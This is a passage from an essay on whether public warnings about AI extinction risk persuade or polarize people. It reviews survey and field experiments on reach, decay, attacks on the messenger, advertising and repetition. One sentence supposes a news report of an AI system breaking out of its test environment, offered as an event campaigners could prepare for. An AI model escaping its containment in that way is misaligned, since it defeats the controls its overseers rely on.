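All of these comparisons are between surveys. They show that a different group of participants would probably give similar answers, but not whether people respond the same way outside a survey.

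### Getting people to read a warning

A message can persuade people only if it reaches them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that research on persuasion by AI has mostly ignored this step. The experiments on AI warnings have mostly ignored it too. In one of Chen, Kalla and colleagues' experiments, with 5,198 participants, some people watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points.

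Participants had to watch the video, and the researchers told them to pay careful attention. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how large the effect would be if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% of the effect in the survey, with answers ranging from 1% to 60%.

These are guesses by well-informed people, and the range is too wide to plan a campaign on. Chen and colleagues used the lowest guess, 1%. About five of the 13 points remained after five weeks, and 1% of five points is one lasting change of mind per 2,000 showings. At $50 per 1,000 showings, that is $100 per person persuaded. The median guess gives about $7.

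People see advertisements whether they want to or not, but they have to choose to read a long article or have a conversation, and few do. When the team advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for talking to the chatbot, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages. The people who respond are also likely to be unusual. As an extreme example, almost everyone in the Harvard audience for Nate Soares's talk already considered extinction risk a global priority.

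#### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a warning raises concern by eight points among people who read it in an experiment. A campaign gets it to a quarter of the public, and 40% of the effect is still there when people next think about the subject. The change in the whole public is then

8 points × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.8 points

The eight points and the quarter are invented. The 40% is close to a result from Chen and colleagues, who found that five points of the chatbot's 13-point effect on support for the lower fees lasted (38%). But 57% of its effect on an average of three related questions lasted, so the apparent rate of decay depends on the outcome measured.

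In a country with about 260 million adults, a change of 0.8 points is roughly two million people, which is a lot for one campaign. But it would be too small to detect in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about three points. The calculation also assumes that everyone reached pays as much attention as a survey participant. If ordinary viewing produces only 14% of the effect, the change falls to about 0.1 points.

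By the same arithmetic, a warning can polarize the public without polarizing the participants in an experiment. The next table assumes that Democrats start out more concerned. It keeps the eight-point effect in both parties and the 40%, and changes only who sees the warning.

| Where the warning appears | Democrats reached | Republicans reached | Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans | Change in the gap |
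|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media that both parties use equally | 25% | 25% | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Mostly media that Democrats use | 40% | 10% | +1.3 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Mostly media that Republicans use | 10% | 40% | +0.3 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

The 72/54 warning widened the gap by eight points among its readers. If it reached a quarter of each party, it would widen the gap in the public by 0.8 points, and a tolerance frame that halved its polarizing effect would reduce that increase by 0.4 points. On these figures, the choice of newspaper, podcast or television channel matters more than the frame. A survey experiment cannot detect the effect of that choice because it assigns every participant a message.

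### Decay and opposing messages

Most framing experiments measure opinion only once, as Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) complain, although political arguments go on for months. Dennis Chong and James Druckman had tried to correct this in experiments published in 2010, which gave participants competing frames either together or days or weeks apart. When participants received the frames together, the effects tended to cancel out. When they received them apart, the effect of the first had usually faded by the time the second came, and most people leaned towards whichever they had heard last.

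If AI warnings work like this, a leaflet about extinction in March would do little to protect readers against a speech in April about falling behind China. The leaflet's effect may fade even if nobody argues against it. Battiston and colleagues found that their fictitious politician's influence on policy preferences had disappeared after two months, and the reductions in partisan hostility in other experiments rarely lasted more than a few weeks.

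One exception gives some support to rationality frames. In Chong and Druckman's study, people who evaluated the information carefully as they received it held more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard earlier. A request to think carefully might therefore make a warning's effect last longer, even if it did not reduce defensiveness. It would do the same for an opponent's argument that came first. The result also partly reflects differences between people, so a sentence in a leaflet may not make a casual reader careful.

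Experiments can also understate the effect of warnings if most participants have already read about AI escaping human control. The control group has then seen warnings too, so the experiment measures only the effect of one more, which could be close to zero even if the first changed many minds. Experiments from early 2024 probably have less of this problem than new ones would, since far more people have now heard such warnings from AI companies themselves.

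### Attacks on the messenger

Opponents can also go after the person giving the warning. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* measured what such an attack does to a chatbot. The 2,144 American participants each held some belief that most economists reject, for example that every job taken by an immigrant is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it over three exchanges. Before the conversation, they saw one of four things:

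| What participants saw first | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| A general warning that AI systems can be biased | No significant difference from seeing nothing |
| A claim that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party | 0.93 |
| The same claim, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party | 0.86 |

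The longest attack reduced the chatbot's influence by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34% to 22%. Adding Altman to the attack made little difference, since the claim about training data alone had reduced persuasion by 23%.

The participants who had read the attack wrote more and argued more than the others, as identity-protective cognition would predict if they saw the chatbot as an opponent. Asking them to think harder might not have helped, because they were already putting in more effort.

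The 28% reduction is for a machine's messages about economics, so it is only a rough guide for a human campaigner warning about AI. A similar reduction would still affect polarization. Suppose a warning raises concern by eight points in both parties. If Republicans hear that the group behind it is full of Democratic donors, and their response falls by 28%, their concern rises by only 5.8 points. The same warning then widens the gap between the parties by about two points.

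A campaigner can't prevent such attacks, but she can make them harder by having prominent supporters in both parties. The general warning about bias didn't measurably weaken the chatbot's effect, which suggests that a tolerance frame admitting the writer may be wrong is unlikely to do much damage.

### Real advertisements

The experiments so far used texts and videos that researchers chose. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign while it was going on. The 59 experiments ran over 29 weeks, with representative samples totaling 34,000 people. The control group saw an advertisement for car insurance.

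On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People had to watch the advertisements as part of a survey and answered its questions straight afterwards, so the effects on ordinary viewers were probably smaller.

Nor did the effects differ greatly between parties. The average effect on opinion of a candidate, measured on a five-point scale, was 0.035 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.10. That difference is tiny, but the upper end of the interval is nearly twice the overall average effect. The experiments rule out advertisements that greatly polarize their viewers, but they don't establish that both parties respond equally.

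The 59 results also show how easily researchers could wrongly conclude that messages backfire. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on opinion of a candidate, readers would have seen four, three of them in the wrong direction, including one of nearly half a point. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the only effect in the intended direction as somewhat over 0.4 points, correcting a larger figure in the article. The complete set shows small positive effects that vary from one experiment to the next by about as much as chance would predict.

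Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured effects outside a survey in a field experiment, randomly varying where digital advertisements ran and then looking at the Democratic vote in each precinct. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times but had only a small effect, which the researchers could estimate fairly precisely. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock says that the small effects he found there could still decide a close election.

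A presidential election may be a poor model for public opinion about AI risk. By autumn 2016 nearly every American had an opinion of Donald Trump, while many people have no settled view of AI. Warnings about AI could therefore change opinions more than campaign advertisements do, but those changes could also be easier to undo.

### A month of climate videos

The most encouraging field experiment concerns climate change. In the summer of 2019, Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues ran videos on Facebook, YouTube and other websites in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers randomly chose which zip codes would get the videos. The speakers, chosen to appeal to conservatives, included a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman and an evangelical Christian scientist. People in the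 chosen areas received about seven videos each over a month, alongside everything else they saw online. Afterwards the team surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from areas without the videos.

| Belief about global warming | Republicans without videos | Republicans with videos | Democrats without videos | Democrats with videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans cause it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
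| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | not reported | not reported |

These are large effects for online advertising. They suggest that seven exposures to well-chosen speakers can have more effect than a single exposure to a text, even when people are free to ignore them. But the estimates are imprecise. If half of the 540 Republicans were in each group, the 95% interval is about −1 to 15 points for the seven-point difference and about 8 to 24 for the 16-point difference. The true intervals are probably wider, because whole zip codes were assigned rather than individuals.

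Goldberg's team reached Republicans, as it intended, but Democrats moved almost as far on whether global warming is real and whether humans cause it. The gap between the parties went from 54 points to 53 on the first question and from 57 to 56 on the second. The parties might have come noticeably closer only on harm to future generations, since The Journalist's Resource mentions increases among Democrats only for the other two beliefs. Democrats were already near the top of the scale on the first question, so their answers to it may understate how persuasive they found the videos.

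The experiment also does not show that the speakers' backgrounds caused the effects. No participants saw the same arguments from a liberal environmentalist, and an ordinary scientist might have been equally persuasive. Democrats responded too, which suggests that the arguments themselves, or repeated exposure to them, caused some of the change. Researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted.

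### A catastrophe on television

The nearest historical equivalent to a mass warning of extinction is *The Day After*, an American television film that ABC broadcast on November 20, 1983. It gave an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and its aftermath, and about 100 million people watched.

Researchers who surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast generally found little immediate change in their opinions on nuclear policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* claims that the film influenced public opinion, which is hard to reconcile with these surveys unless it did so slowly or by making people care more about views they already held. Opinions may have changed little because Americans had lived with the threat of nuclear war for more than thirty years, and the film added few arguments they had not heard. Viewers also heard a reply almost at once, because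 ABC followed the film with a discussion in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the government's policy.

Such surveys cannot isolate the film's effect, because people chose whether to watch it, and those who didn't still heard about it from newspapers and colleagues. The film may also have had an effect through a few influential viewers. Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast, wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Historians would have to judge whether it changed his policy, and an experiment on the general public would not have detected such an effect.

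### Repetition and news events

The 0.8-point result was for one warning seen once. Real campaigns repeat their messages, but in one framing experiment with 1,324 participants, showing people the same frame several times did not consistently strengthen its effect. Goldberg's videos may have done better because different speakers gave their reasons for the same conclusion, rather than repeating the same message.

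News can move opinion much more than a single message can. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by more than ten points in both parties within a few months in 2026. No single message in any of the large experiments had a lasting effect of that size on both parties. A local controversy reaches people through neighbors, newspapers and politicians of their own party at the same time, and it continues for months, so its effect has less chance to fade. Small experimental effects therefore don't show that the public's views on AI are fixed.

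This gives campaigners a reason to prepare for events. A report that an AI system has broken out of its test environment will draw more attention than any group could buy, and for a few days people will want someone to explain it. The Zika experiment suggests that the first explanations could also determine whether the incident becomes associated with one party. But opinion on data centers is a poor guide to how far opinion on extinction could move, because residents can see a data center being built, unlike a risk of extinction.

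### Guessing which message will work

Campaigners have reason to test a frame rather than trust their own sense of what will persuade their audience. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 real messages on 21 issues, such as legalizing marijuana and canceling student debt, in an experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict which messages had worked. The professionals did barely better than chance. They were also not meaningfully better than 21,247 members of the public who made the same predictions, after the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate how persuadable people are.

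Experience and expertise on the issue made no difference to how well political professionals predicted which messages would persuade people. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the professionals were directly involved in writing messages, so the task was close to their daily work.

People sometimes predict the effects of messages better than this. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how seven messages about masks would affect Democrats and Republicans. Their forecasts were somewhat related to the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople. All three groups overestimated the effects, particularly among Democrats. The two studies asked about different kinds of message, but neither supports relying on instinct to judge how much a frame will help.

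Asking an audience which message it finds persuasive is also no substitute for an experiment. Chen and colleagues note that people's ratings of a message rarely match how far it changes minds. This is another reason to be careful with campaigners' rankings of AI messages. Testing can be worth the money because messages differ somewhat in how well they persuade. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others, by small amounts that still mattered to a campaign.

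### A field test of AI warnings

Hoes and Gilardi, Battiston and colleagues, and Social Change Lab all gave their AI messages to people who were taking a survey. A researcher could instead follow Goldberg's example and run advertisements with a plain warning in some randomly chosen areas, advertisements with a tolerance-framed warning in others, and none in the rest. The researcher could then survey people a month later without mentioning the advertisements.

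The number of respondents she needs depends on whom she surveys. By the earlier arithmetic for a yes-or-no question, she needs about 122,500 for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.8-point change in the whole public. If she can deliver the warning to known people and interview only them and a matching control group, the expected change is 8 × 0.40 = 3.2 points, and about 7,700 respondents are enough. Detecting a polarizing effect of the same 3.2 points takes about 30,600. To learn whether the tolerance frame halves that polarizing effect, she would again need about 122,500 people in the two groups that saw a warning, and more if she assigned whole areas instead of individuals. A field experiment can therefore realistically show whether AI warnings persuade or divide people outside a survey. Frames will probably have to be compared in survey experiments, where the effects are larger and participants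 are cheaper to reach.
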